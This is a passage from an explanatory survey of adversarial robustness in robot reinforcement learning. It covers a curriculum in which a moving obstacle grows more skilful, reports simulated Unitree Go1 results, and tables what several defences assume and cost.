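A moving obstacle poses a problem similar to that of the hostile maze builder. If it blocks the robot perfectly from the start, the robot never reaches its target and has nothing to learn from. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) have the obstacle move almost randomly at first and become more skilful as the robot improves.

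The robot has policy $\mu$ and the obstacle has policy $\nu$. They play

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; J(\mu,\nu) + \beta H(\mu) - \alpha H(\nu)$$

where $J$ is the robot's return and $H$ measures how random a policy is. The *temperature* $\alpha$ controls the obstacle's skill. At high temperatures, the obstacle gains more from moving randomly than from blocking the robot.

For a simple case, suppose the obstacle chooses once between a useful move worth 1 to it and a useless move worth 0. Its best policy under this formula is to choose the useful move with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\alpha})$:

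| Temperature | Chance of the useful move |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% |

The method draws the temperature from a distribution that gradually moves towards zero. It makes the obstacle harder only while the robot's average return stays above a set threshold, and it limits the size of each increase in difficulty. PAIRED also keeps its tasks solvable, but it needs a second agent to do so.

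The researchers tested this on the four-legged Unitree Go1, but only in simulation. The robot trained with one obstacle that could move from side to side. The test added two fixed obstacles in random positions. Over ten training runs, the average robustness score was 0.39. Robots trained against a hostile obstacle without the gradual schedule scored 0.13, and those trained with a fixed or randomly moving obstacle scored 0.

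The published table has percent signs after these numbers, but they are probably fractions, so 0.39 would mean success in 39% of trials. If so, the schedule tripled the success rate, but the robot still failed in most trials. The robot can also handle only one moving obstacle in front of it at a time, so two people with trolleys could be enough to defeat it.

### What the defences assume and what they cost

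A defence can fail against attacks it doesn't cover, or it can make the robot worse at its normal job. The last three rows of the table show defences from earlier sections for comparison.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Cost in normal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on one wall | A similar wall on the same map, chosen before retraining | Not reported |
| Recognizing altered routes | The defender has the original and current maps | None for the agent, but the VIN must plan twice |
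| Regret-based training | The maze generator can produce the attacker's change | Longer training; effect on a familiar map not reported |
| Gradually smarter obstacle | One moving obstacle at a time | Not reported |
| Training against disturbing forces | Forces on chosen body parts, up to a limit | From about 1% worse to 8% better without disturbances |
| Safety filter on a humanoid | The sensors detect the obstacle | Trips about 14% longer among familiar obstacles |
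| Module that predicts consequences | The image shows enough to predict the harm | Success in safe scenes falls from 87.1% to 82.0% |

The missing figures matter because robots spend most of their time in unaltered surroundings. A retrained agent that coped with every added wall but took twice as long on the clean map would be a poor choice for most warehouses. The researchers could easily measure performance on the clean map, since they already have the map and the agent.

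Training on varied mazes exposes an agent to many more changes than retraining on one wall, but the test mazes in these studies were fixed in advance. An attacker would instead search for a maze that defeats the finished agent. Such a search by Bhatt and colleagues, described earlier, found a nearly empty maze that defeated an agent trained with a regret-based method.

The filter and the consequence-predicting module check each movement as the robot makes it, and they don't require the robot's policy to have trained on the attacker's change. But they can only prevent harm, so a developer would still need varied training to help the robot finish its job.
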